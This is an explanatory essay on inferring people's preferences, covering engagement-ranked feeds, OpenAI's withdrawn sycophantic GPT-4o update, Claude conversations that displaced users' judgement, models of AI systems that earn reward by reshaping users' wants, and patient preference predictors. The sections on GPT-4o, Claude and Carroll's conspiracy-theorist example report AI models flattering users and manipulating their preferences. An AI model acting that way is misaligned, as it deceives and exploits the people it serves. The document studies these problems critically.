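A party host who sees that a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses this example to introduce a mathematical model of social media. In the model, the people running the platform care only about making users happy, not about profit, but they can observe only how long users stay.

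Each user has an impulsive part and a considered part. If a post appeals to the impulsive part, the user moves on to the next post automatically. Otherwise, the considered part decides whether to stay. It also decides whether to open the app in the first place. Four numbers describe what happens:

- v is the average value of a post to the considered part while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could have done in that time.
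- q is the chance, after each post, that the considered part still wants more.
- p is the chance that a post hooks the impulsive part.

On average, the considered part stays interested for 1/(1 − q) posts and gains v − W from each. Impulse then keeps the user scrolling for another p/(1 − p) posts, each of which wastes time worth W. An average visit therefore gives

posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

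net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

Suppose v is 1.6, W is 1 and q is 0.8, and the platform makes its posts steadily harder to resist:

| Chance that a post hooks the user (p) | Posts viewed per visit | Net value of a visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.8 | None, because the user stays away | A visit would be worth −1 |

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only p, the setting that keeps users on it longest gives them no net value. Managers who kept raising p would see engagement climb until users suddenly quit.

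Longer visits can also be a good sign. If the platform kept p at zero and held the considered part's interest for longer, raising q to 0.875, the user would again view 8 posts but would gain 4.8. The platform can't tell from the length of the visit which change has happened. Posts that hook people may also tend to be better. If v is 1.6 + 0.8p, for example, the value of a visit rises from 3 to 4 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, but falls to zero by the time p reaches about 0.87, when visits average 11.5 posts.

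The model shows how a platform could harm people while trying to please them, but not that the considered part is the real user. The formula for net value leaves out what each post is worth to the impulsive part. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that one could describe the person as having two inconsistent sets of preferences, and say that they are choosing to side with the long-run self. That choice seems fair to someone who keeps deleting and reinstalling the app, but less clearly fair to someone who enjoys an hour of silly videos and disapproves afterwards only because they think they ought to.

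### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people want the posts that hold their attention. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X) and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying or lingering for two minutes. For comparison, they also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all these tweets in random order.

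The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much something typically varies), and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. After reading the tweets the algorithm selected, people felt angrier and thought worse of the other political side, though they also felt slightly happier.

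For each tweet, the researchers asked people whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. Overall, people slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked the political tweets it selected 0.18 standard deviations less than those in the chronological feed. Twitter's own experiments had nevertheless found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site.

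Milli and colleagues built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets that the person most wanted to see, out of the roughly twenty they had rated. This feed contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's. However, almost all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The feed also contained fewer tweets from political opponents. The researchers then added a standard that the participants had not stated, breaking ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile ones. This greatly reduced hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side.

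The survey is evidence that engagement is a poor guide to what people would choose deliberately, at least in politics. It does not establish what people really want, or that the algorithm exploits their weaknesses. Being surveyed can affect people's answers, and they may give the ones they think reflect well on them. The question also concerned only one kind of tweet at a time. Someone might say no to every annoying tweet from the other side, yet decide after considering the feed as a whole that they ought to hear from their opponents.

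The survey is also not clearly more reflective where the two measures differ. Earlier research on Facebook found that ranking by stated preferences showed people less content from their own racial or religious group, which suggested that favouring one's own group was an automatic bias. Milli and colleagues found the opposite for politics, and suggest that people may favour their own political side deliberately. However, the pool held only about twenty tweets, and the algorithm had picked about half of them, so people may have had few civil opponents to choose from.

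### Likes and replies

People's behaviour on a platform doesn't reveal a single preference either. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American X users about nineteen basic values, such as caring, tradition and achievement. They used a language model to label the values expressed in posts, then calculated how closely the ranking of values in each person's feed matched the person's own ranking, on a scale from 1 (a perfect match) to −1 (the reverse order).

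Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average score of 0.30. But the values the algorithm promoted within those posts scored −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the Republican score was slightly positive.

Over the next 24 hours, people's likes and reposts fitted their stated values fairly well, with scores between 0.22 and 0.41. Replies scored only 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats. X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, so people who argue with posts they dislike may be causing the algorithm to show them more such posts. Epstein and colleagues haven't tested this explanation, and their engagement data came from only 149 people and included few replies.

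A person may also reply to attack a post that offends their values. They are then acting on those values, and the mistake is to treat the reply as a request for more such posts. An engineer could correct this by interpreting replies better, but that wouldn't help with a person who both wants to argue and wishes they argued less.

### The chatbot that agreed too much

Chatbot companies can ask for approval directly, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. In April 2025, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, updated its GPT-4o model and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

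OpenAI trains its models to produce answers that score highly on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and popularity with users. For this update, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI believed the update's changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been restraining flattery. It thought the ratings had probably contributed, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

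Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests of behaviour looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off. No test in the launch process measured flattery, and managers trusted the users' response over the testers' doubts. The rollout, which OpenAI later described as "the wrong call", finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and started restoring the old version on Monday.

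OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement from a few days earlier, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This is sensible, but the episode doesn't show that the same people who liked the flattery later rejected it. OpenAI didn't publish ratings that followed individual users over time, so some may have liked the update throughout while others disliked it from the start. The testers were also judging something different from what the users were rating, since they knew the company's written rules for its models, which discourage flattery even when a user enjoys it.

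### Approval now and regret later

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about how approval changes. The researchers used automated tools to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, without reading them directly. They looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs about reality, replace the person's own judgement about what matters, or lead them to act against their values. In some, people repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner, and Claude wrote complete messages with emojis and advised them how many hours to wait before sending them.

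Anthropic estimates that severe cases occur in between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 conversations, depending on the subject. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with at least moderate potential for such harm received more thumbs-up ratings than average. Sharma and colleagues also found people who had sent messages written by Claude and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

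According to The Decoder, a technology news site, approval was below average in conversations where people seemed to have acted on Claude's scripts or its judgements about what matters. This suggests that a rating given straight after an answer may not reflect what the person will think after using it. But the comparison is between different conversations, not one person's ratings over time. People whose messages were well received also have less reason to come back and say so. And the researchers treat regret as evidence of harm, so some of the difference in approval may come from how they classified the conversations.

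Sharma and colleagues call judgements "inauthentic" when they don't reflect a person's deeper values, which they think each person must discover for themselves. That comes close to assuming that everyone has a true set of values to discover. The term reasonably describes someone who says a message didn't sound like them, but it is harder to apply to someone who has thought about it and is happy to let an assistant decide. The researchers allow that the high ratings could reflect a lasting human desire to defer.

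The Decoder reports that the fall in approval didn't occur among people who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to have acted on them. Waiting for a person's later judgement doesn't help if the conversation has changed the standards or beliefs they judge it by.

### When the system changes what people want

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. This resembles the exercise class, but the assistant may also have helped to change her mind. If its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it might have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat vegetables. Alice would be truly satisfied, although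 her earlier self might be horrified.

To study such cases, Carroll and colleagues extend the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning. At each step, there is a situation s and a state of mind θ, which includes the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state of mind has its own reward function, R_θ. When the AI acts, it can change both the situation and the state of mind:

(s, θ) → action → (s′, θ′).

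A person can therefore value the same event differently before and after the AI acts. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous when no way of acting is best according to every state of mind the person could reach.

In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. As he is now, Bob rates being shown them at −100. If he sees them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist who rates them at +100. Suppose that both versions of Bob rate doing nothing at 0, and compare three steps of conspiracy theories with three steps of nothing:

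| Who judges | Conspiracy theories at every step | Nothing at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 0 |
| Bob the conspiracy theorist | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | 0 |
| Whichever Bob exists at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 |

An AI that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur will turn him into a conspiracy theorist, because the later rewards outweigh the initial loss. Most people would say the conspiracy theorist's opinion shouldn't count, since the AI created it. But suppose the AI shows Bob operas instead, which he hates at first and comes to love. The rewards could be the same, yet many people would be glad of the change. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure sometimes doesn't determine which Bob to listen to, even when we know every reward function and how each one changes.

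### Eight ways to choose a judge

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an AI could pursue when a person's wants may change. Each has a weakness:

| Whose evaluation counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The AI can gain by making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so successful manipulation pays |
| The person at the start | The AI resists later changes of mind, and may make the later person miserable |
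| The person as they would have developed without the AI | The AI gives up on helping them develop in a better way, and may still influence them badly |
| The person at each moment, but the AI must not alter how they would have developed | Often the AI can only do nothing |
| The person now, ignoring all later effects | The AI plans less well, and quick forms of influence still pay |
| One version of the person, chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to make that choice, and serving that version may still change the person |
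| Every version the person could become, each able to veto anything worse than doing nothing | Often the AI can only do nothing |

A feed that adds up clicks as they happen relies on the person's preferences at each moment. Training a chatbot on human ratings is closer to relying on their preferences at the end, because people rate an answer after it may already have flattered or misled them.

Carroll and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that an AI is safer when it relies on a person's initial preferences, even though it then gains nothing directly from changing their opinion. A therapy chatbot that learned what a patient liked on the first day might keep encouraging the unhealthy patterns of thought that the patient approved of then. They also adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek badly wants to be a poet but would dislike the life. An AI serving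 his first wish would push him into poetry and keep him there long after he had come to hate it.

Making the AI more short-sighted isn't a general solution. An AI that plans only one step ahead has no reason to spend weeks changing someone's politics, but it will still offer clickbait, which gets clicks immediately. An AI that plans further ahead can take into account that clickbait makes people stop trusting its recommendations, but slower kinds of influence also become worthwhile.

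The veto is the most cautious of the eight. It allows the AI to influence a person as long as every version of them would be at least as well off, by its own standards, as if the AI had done nothing. An AI tutor could be allowed if no version of the student would regret the lessons. But every version the person could become has a veto, even those that may never exist. If Bob could become a conspiracy theorist who would hate being warned about conspiracy theories, the AI couldn't warn him.

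### Is there a true reward behind the changes?

One objection is that these are just different views of one true reward function, which already accounts for how Bob's tastes might change. Carroll and colleagues question whether a person has such a function, because it would require one correct way to weigh the person's different selves. They still treat it as a useful abstraction, since it lets them ask what an AI would need to find the function.

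They see two ways an AI might learn the true function. It could correct people's feedback for every bias and inconsistency, but it would need an accurate model of human error, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't supply one. Or it could put people in a state of mind where they give perfect feedback, but nobody can be fully informed, impartial and calm about everything. So even if the true function exists, the function an AI learns will probably differ from it, and will seem to change as the person changes.

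The abstraction is also useful once someone has decided how to weigh the different selves. A reward function that depends on the whole history can then represent that decision, and an AI can act on it. For example, the function could give full weight to Alice's wishes when she is healthy and less when she is ill.

Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic that AI assistants could learn to make acceptable compromises when a person's wants are changing. People often manage to help friends in this situation without any theory of which self should count.

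### Constructive alignment

Kanwal and Tran propose limits on how an AI may change people, an approach they call constructive alignment. They think that AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, so the aim should be to govern that influence. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. The AI tries to improve its best estimate of the person's well-being, subject to five constraints:

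- Inner coherence: it doesn't cause too much conflict between the layers.
- Reflective endorsement: the person isn't too dissatisfied when looking back.
- Bounded influence: the person's preferences don't move too far or too fast from where they would otherwise have gone.
- Epistemic integrity: the AI doesn't increase the factual errors that shape what the person wants.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure the AI is about what the person wants, the more it keeps their options open.

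Several constraints are better than one because Bob the conspiracy theorist might happily endorse his conversion, even though the AI would have broken the limits on influence and false beliefs to achieve it.

The constraints are harder to apply when neither of a person's conflicting wants rests on an error. As with Joe's cake and fruit, giving up either want would make the exerciser more coherent, and they might later approve of either change. A limit on influence would slow the assistant down but wouldn't determine which want it should support.

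The limit on influence has its own difficulty. Kanwal and Tran measure how far the person's preferences are from a baseline at each step, add up these distances, and require that

d₁ + d₂ + … + d_T ≤ B,

where B is the total influence allowed. A lasting change therefore counts again at every step. If an AI shifts someone's preferences by 0.1 and the change lasts, it uses up 1 after ten steps and 10 after a hundred. An AI that helped someone lose the desire to smoke would eventually exceed any fixed limit, unless the designers raised the limit over time or chose a baseline in which the person would have quit anyway.

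Choosing the baseline is a judgement about which influences are acceptable. Kanwal and Tran suggest that doing very little might be the right comparison in some settings, while a human tutor might be the right one for an educational system. They admit a baseline of no intervention works badly when someone's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. They also leave open how to define the layers, measure conflict between them and set the limits, and say these choices depend partly on values.

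Kanwal and Tran's proposal still contains something like a hidden goal. The AI tries to estimate R*, the person's "true experienced well-being", which nobody can observe directly. R* combines how well the person's life goes with how far it satisfies their preferences, but Kanwal and Tran don't say how to weigh the two when they conflict. Some of the constraints would be useful even if no such quantity exists. An assistant can avoid spreading falsehoods and leave tomorrow's class easy to change without knowing whether the person would be better off staying in bed.

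## Predicting the choices of patients who cannot speak

A doctor can't ask an unconscious patient anything, and may have only minutes to decide whether to restart the patient's heart. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites studies in which a quarter to a third of adults in hospital could not decide for themselves when an important decision came up. Someone else has to decide for them, and withholding treatment is also a decision, so there is strong pressure to work out what the patient really wants.

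### Deciding as the patient would have decided

When a patient cannot speak, someone else, usually a close relative, decides for them. In many countries, that person is supposed to use substituted judgement, which means making the choice the patient would have made. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this idea into a factual question, what the patient would have decided in these circumstances, and a moral claim, that the relative ought to decide the same way.

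Relatives and doctors rely on substituted judgement when the patient left no clear instructions. If the patient stated a choice beforehand, ideally in a written advance directive, that choice takes priority. If nobody knows anything about the patient's values, the decision-makers choose whatever would benefit the patient most. Most cases fall between these two, because most people never write a directive and many directives are too vague to settle the decision. Medical knowledge may not settle it either, for example when one treatment offers a longer life and another a more comfortable one.

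The factual question has an answer only if there is a particular choice the patient would have made. That is plausible for a committed Jehovah's Witness who needs a blood transfusion, but less plausible for someone who never thought about living on a ventilator and whose answer might have depended on how the doctor put the question.

### How often relatives are right

The main review of how well relatives predict patients' choices is *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006). It combined 16 studies in which people said what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations, and their next of kin or chosen representatives tried to predict the answers. Across 2,595 pairs of people, 68% of the 19,526 predictions were right. Representatives did no better if the patient had picked them or had discussed treatment with them beforehand.

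Later papers sometimes make relatives seem less accurate. Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) say in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* that relatives are wrong in a third to a half of cases. Being wrong half the time on a yes-or-no question would be no better than tossing a coin, but the 2006 review supports the figure of a third.

If 80 out of 100 patients want resuscitation, someone who always answers yes will be right 80% of the time without knowing anything about them, so a coin flip may not be the right comparison.

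### How often patients change their minds

Patients' own answers change too. Prince and colleagues cite research in which only about 70% of preferences for end-of-life care were stable. Yet policies that encourage people to write directives assume that their choices will last, as Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014) point out in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*.

Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, reviewed 25 more recent studies with 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once. Some of this could be noise. Suppose a patient has a settled view but has a 10% chance of misreporting it each time someone asks. The chance that the patient's answers will not all match is

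two interviews: 1 − 0.9² − 0.1² = 18%

seven interviews: 1 − 0.9⁷ − 0.1⁷ ≈ 52%.

Researchers in these studies interviewed patients between two and seven times. Among the better studies, the share of patients who changed their answers was about 7 percentage points higher for each extra interview, while the length of the study made no clear difference. Random variation in patients' answers would produce roughly this pattern, although the comparison covers only 15 studies.

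Noise probably doesn't explain all of the changes, since several studies linked them to patients' health, mood and understanding of their prognosis. In one, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to shift towards aggressive treatment. A patient who changes their mind may be correcting a mistake, responding to new circumstances or having a bad week, so the latest answer isn't automatically the best one.

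### Asking what similar people want

If relatives are wrong a third of the time, statistics might do better. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* suggested a database that would tell doctors, for example, that 90% of people like the patient would want a breathing tube in this situation. Rid and Wendler (2014), in *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*, worked out how to build such a tool, which they call a patient preference predictor:

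1. Survey a representative sample of adults with 110 to 130 questions. These cover their age, religion, health, experience of hospitals and general goals, such as living longer or avoiding pain.
2. Ask the same people whether they would want treatment in a range of situations. Each description specifies how impaired they would already be, how burdensome the treatment is, what condition it might leave them in, how likely that is and how long it would last.
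3. Fit a statistical model that connects people's characteristics to their answers.
4. Enter the characteristics of an actual patient, such as a 57-year-old woman with a college education who is unconscious after a head injury, and read off the treatment she would most likely prefer.

Doctors would use the predictor only when they knew neither what the patient wanted nor which treatment was best. The prediction could either inform the discussion or serve as a default that relatives may overrule.

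*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) presented the first working version, which used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model learned from demographic data, one from information likely to be in medical records, and one from fuller information about personal preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the people's partners, and the best was right 70.6% of the time.

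This is a real but modest achievement. The best model was wrong in nearly three cases out of ten, on a single survey question that both healthy and sick people answered. The result shows that a program can predict such answers about as well as relatives usually do, but not that people would have stuck to their answers in an emergency.

### A model of one patient

Critics objected that a prediction based on other people's preferences doesn't respect the patient as an individual, even when it is accurate. In response, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed fine-tuning a language model on one patient's emails, blog posts, social media and medical records, in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. Fine-tuning takes a model that has already learned from general text and trains it further, so that it is more likely to produce text like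 the new material. Relatives could then describe the decision and ask the model what the patient would choose.

In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues say they are still working on a prototype. The closest tests of a language model on treatment choices used synthetic patients. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues created 50 from the answers of real people who had had cancer. Each synthetic patient made 48 choices between two treatments that differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost. Given 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with 70.5% accuracy. Given only five, it was 53% accurate, barely better than chance.

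*Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), a follow-up by the same team, tested GPT-4 on 605 synthetic patients choosing between donor kidneys. GPT-4 predicted a missing choice with 75.5% accuracy after seeing one other choice and 80.0% after seeing five. But the researchers had given each synthetic patient definite preferences, drawn from a statistical model, and generated the choices from them. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 can partly recover preferences that exist, but not whether real patients have definite preferences.

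### Why consistency limits accuracy

Researchers have tested models of real people more thoroughly outside medicine. A digital twin is a model built to answer questions as a particular person would. Researchers usually compare its accuracy with test-retest consistency, how often people give the same answer when asked the same question later.

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) describes the two best-known projects. In the first, Park and colleagues built digital twins of 1,052 people. Twins based on interviews and surveys matched people's answers to a national survey 86% as well as the people matched their own answers when asked again, compared with 74% for twins given only demographic facts. The second project used Twin-2K-500, a dataset of 2,058 Americans who each answered more than 500 questions, and its twins were 71.7% accurate. People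 repeated their own answers about 82% of the time, so the twins reached about 87.7% of the human benchmark.

The 86% is the twins' accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeated their own answers. If people repeated 80% of their answers, the twins would be right about 69% of the time. Earp and colleagues cite a figure of about 85% from this line of research as plain accuracy, which overstates how accurate the twins were.

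People's inconsistency limits how accurate any predictor can be. Suppose a patient would accept a treatment 80% of the time when asked and refuse it the other 20%, with nothing to indicate which answer is coming. Even for someone who knew these odds, the best strategy would be to predict acceptance every time, and that would be wrong 20% of the time.

However, test-retest consistency is only a rough measure of this limit. Two of the patient's answers would agree with probability

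0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68,

so the best predictor, at 80%, would beat the patient's own consistency of 68%. A twin could score over 100% of the benchmark simply by giving everyone's most common answer. The benchmark also depends on how long researchers wait before asking again. Consistency over two weeks says little about a patient who last mentioned the subject ten years ago.

### Accurate twins that know little about individuals

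Wang and colleagues examined whether twins could replace some of the people in a study. They used the Twin-2K-500 data to reconstruct twelve psychology experiments, each comparing people's answers under two conditions. In the framing experiment, changing the description shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' answers by 0.94, so on average the twins reacted much as people did.

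The researchers checked whether the twins predicted who would answer unusually high or low compared with others who saw the same description. For framing, the correlation between people and their own twins was 0.003. The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028, and only two experiments exceeded 0.10. A twin can be right fairly often, like the person who always says yes to resuscitation, and still provide almost no information about who the exceptions are.

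This severely limits how many people the twins could replace. Even with unlimited predictions, the largest possible reduction in the variance of a result is roughly the square of the correlation. The strongest correlation was 0.26, so the best case was

0.26² ≈ 6.8%.

When the researchers simulated studies that had recruited only 90% of their planned participants, the twins never made up for the missing 10%. The researchers ran 500 simulations for each experiment at its original size.

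The twins came from GPT-4.1-mini, an older model, and many of the experiments had little to do with the information the model was given. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a more favourable test, in which six models predicted how Democrats and Republicans see each other. The best model, GPT-5.4, reached an average correlation of 0.22, but the largest gain in precision was still only 6.9%. Richer descriptions of the respondents improved some models' predictions and worsened others'. Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge twins by how much they reduce uncertainty about people, not just by how well they resemble people on average.

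None of these questions concerned medical treatment, and a twin that knew a patient's religion and medical history might do better. People's answers to a single question are also noisy, which lowers any correlation. Still, a family deciding for one patient needs the individual information that was mostly missing here.

### A perfect prediction could still conflict

Suppose a twin predicted every answer correctly. If the patient would accept an operation when told its survival rate but refuse it when told its death rate, the twin would do the same. The family would know both answers but would still have to decide which to follow. The twin could therefore predict the patient's answers without finding a single goal behind them.

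Existing digital twins tend to be more consistent than the people they represent. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) tested six models on the Twin-2K-500 data. The models were between 67.8% and 72.0% accurate, but they reproduced only 5 to 11 of the 16 biases found in the human answers. One question asked about a vaccine that roughly 45% of people typically refuse, and Zhang and Ma give refusal rates of 0.2% to 9.4% for five of the models.

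The twins' consistency comes from how developers trained the models, and there is no reason to think it matches what each person would conclude on reflection. It is therefore not evidence of preference purification, in which a twin would state what each person would choose without their biases. In a hospital, a twin with this trained consistency could wrongly report that a patient would accept treatment, when the patient had their own reasons for refusing.

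### The case for building one anyway

Earp and colleagues accept many of these difficulties but argue that a predictor should be judged against the alternatives. Language models can give different answers when someone rewords a question, but so can people. Relatives often find these decisions very distressing, and might feel less alone with a prediction based on the patient's own words. And if a predictor were more accurate than relatives, ignoring it would mean giving more patients treatment they didn't want.

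They also accept that nobody can fully check a prediction about an actual patient. There may be no record of what the patient thought, and the patient can't answer now. Some patients die before they can say whether the decision was right, and the illness may have changed the views of those who recover. Earp and colleagues propose testing predictors on people who can still answer hypothetical questions. Where possible, researchers would also ask people who are close to losing capacity, and ask them again if they recover.

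These tests could usefully show which method predicts best. But Earp and colleagues present the problem mainly as finding out what the patient would have wanted, and some patients may never have formed a view. Predicting what such a patient would have decided after careful thought raises the same problem as Ruth's choice between the farm and the city, because the decision could depend on what the patient thought about first.

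### Unnecessary or unhelpful?

Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that personalised predictors face a dilemma, because a patient's writings and records either contain evidence of what the patient would want or don't.

If there is evidence of what the patient wanted, relatives would do better to look at it directly. Suppose a patient once wrote to a friend, "Never let them keep me on a machine." It matters whether the patient was joking after watching a hospital drama or serious after a parent's death, and whether they wrote it last month or twenty years ago. Fine-tuning turns the message into tiny adjustments throughout the model, so the family can't see which remarks influenced the prediction or why the patient made them.

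If there is no such evidence, the model will still produce an answer, using patterns from its general training. Marchegiani imagines a model that has learned that people who order Chinese food and watch horror films tend to refuse life support. Even if the prediction were right, it would rest on what other people want, which the personalised version was supposed to avoid. The family might not realise this, because the answer would probably sound like the patient either way.

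Marchegiani instead proposes a patient preference retriever, which would search the patient's writings for passages related to the decision. It would show them word for word, with their date, source and context, and sort them into those for and against treatment. The relatives and doctors would interpret them together.

The dilemma is convincing for the clearest cases but leaves out the many cases in between. In the cancer experiment, for example, none of the choices GPT-4 saw settled the one it had to predict, yet its accuracy rose as it saw more of them. A relative shown 28 such choices would have trouble combining them, and a model could help. But few real patients leave behind a neat list of choices between treatments, as the synthetic patients in the experiment did.

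The retriever also has to select relevant passages, so it could mislead a family by leaving something out. Its main advantage is that it doesn't have to turn conflicting remarks into one answer. If a patient praised a friend for fighting to the end and later said they would hate to be a burden, the family would see both remarks.

### Helping people choose beforehand

Funer and Hempeler would rather put more effort into helping people state their wishes while they still can. They give two reasons for preferring an explicit choice to a prediction. The first is that a choice the patient actually made is usually better evidence than an inference from other data.

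The other reason is that even a perfect prediction would lack the authority of the patient's own decision. Funer and Hempeler quote the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who wrote that advance directives are "performative, not merely evidentiary". Writing one is making a decision, much like voting, and a pollster who could predict someone's vote perfectly still wouldn't be entitled to cast it.

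This is a good reason to give directives priority, though their legal force varies from place to place. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), a study of AI agents in planning for future care, comes from a country where doctors need not follow a patient's recorded wishes about resuscitation but must consider the patient's best interests.

Evidence that preferences change also makes it harder to rely on advance directives. Murali and colleagues recommend preparing patients and families to make decisions when they arise, instead of relying on earlier written instructions. A directive may still have authority after the patient's mood changes, but that authority is harder to defend if the patient wrote it before learning what the illness was like. Digital tools could help by prompting people to review their directives after a diagnosis or a hospital stay, but Funer and Hempeler acknowledge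 that many existing planning programmes have struggled to attract people or get them to think deeply.

Funer and Hempeler accept that predictors may be useful for people who will never write a directive. Earp and colleagues agree that an explicit choice should take priority over a prediction. So the two sides disagree mainly about where to put the effort.

People could also decide in advance how others should use a prediction. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9% said they would want a predictor to play a part if a car accident left them unable to decide, and 15.2% were opposed. Agreeing to this in advance would give the prediction some authority, whether or not it revealed a hidden goal. Someone else might prefer to let their spouse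 decide, even knowing the spouse would sometimes guess wrong.

Earp and colleagues also welcome the suggestion that a predictor fill in a draft directive for the person to correct while they are well. The directive would then record the person's own choice, provided they really considered it. Given the choice blindness experiments, it would be safer to have the person answer before seeing the prediction.

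## Unambiguous choice: a ranking that keeps conflicting choices in view

A family reading a patient's old messages may find some that favour treatment and some that oppose it. People's choices can conflict in the same way. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) shows what a helper can still conclude from conflicting choices. Its criterion, which Thoma defends, ranks one option above another only if the person's choices never conflict about that pair.

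### Options and conditions

Bernheim and Rangel divide every choice situation into a set of options and an ancillary condition. An ancillary condition is a feature of the situation that may affect what the person picks but shouldn't affect how a helper values the result, such as the time of the choice, the wording, or which option is the default. In the exercise log, the classes are the options and the hour at which the person chooses is the ancillary condition.

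Bernheim and Rangel suggest separating the two by asking whether a feature would mean the same if somebody else did the choosing. A car's colour is the same whoever picks the car, so it belongs to the option. But a helper can't choose "a 6 a.m. class that the person chose at bedtime" for someone, because then the helper, not the person, would have chosen the class. In the Amsterdam snack experiment, a person's hunger when the snack arrives would be part of the option, while choosing a week ahead would be an ancillary condition.

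If the time of choosing were part of each option, no option would appear in two situations, and the person's choices would give a helper no guidance.

The welfare-relevant domain is the set of choice situations that a helper takes guidance from. It is a stricter version of the legitimate conditions introduced with the exercise class, because it includes only choices, not judgements the person never acts on.

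### The rule

Option x is unambiguously chosen over y, written x P\* y, if the person never chooses y when x is available, in any situation in the domain.

Suppose the person can take the early class, take the evening class, or miss both and pay a fee. At bedtime they rank the options in that order. At dawn they rank the evening class above the early one, but the fee is still last.

| Options available | Choice at bedtime | Choice at dawn |
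|---|---|---|
| Early class, evening class | Early | Evening |
| Early class, fee | Early | Early |
| Evening class, fee | Evening | Evening |
| All three | Early | Evening |

The person never chooses the fee when they could take a class, so P\* ranks both classes above it. They choose each class over the other at some hour, so P\* ranks neither above the other. If the gym is about to charge for a missed class, an assistant can rebook the person without deciding which of the two friends is right.

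The rule also applies to the mugs. Suppose someone would ask $7.12 for the mug if they owned it but would value it at only $3.12 if they didn't. P\* ranks the mug above any sum below $3.12 and below any sum above $7.12. It doesn't rank the mug against the sums in between, and using it doesn't require deciding which price was the mistake.

### Why the ranking has no cycles

A ranking that put A above B, B above C, and C above A would be useless to a helper, who could go on making "improvements" forever. P\* can't contain such a cycle. If it did, a person offered all three options couldn't choose B because A is available, C because B is available, or A because C is available, so they would choose nothing. This contradicts Bernheim and Rangel's assumptions that the domain includes every finite set of options and that the person always picks something. The same argument rules out longer cycles.

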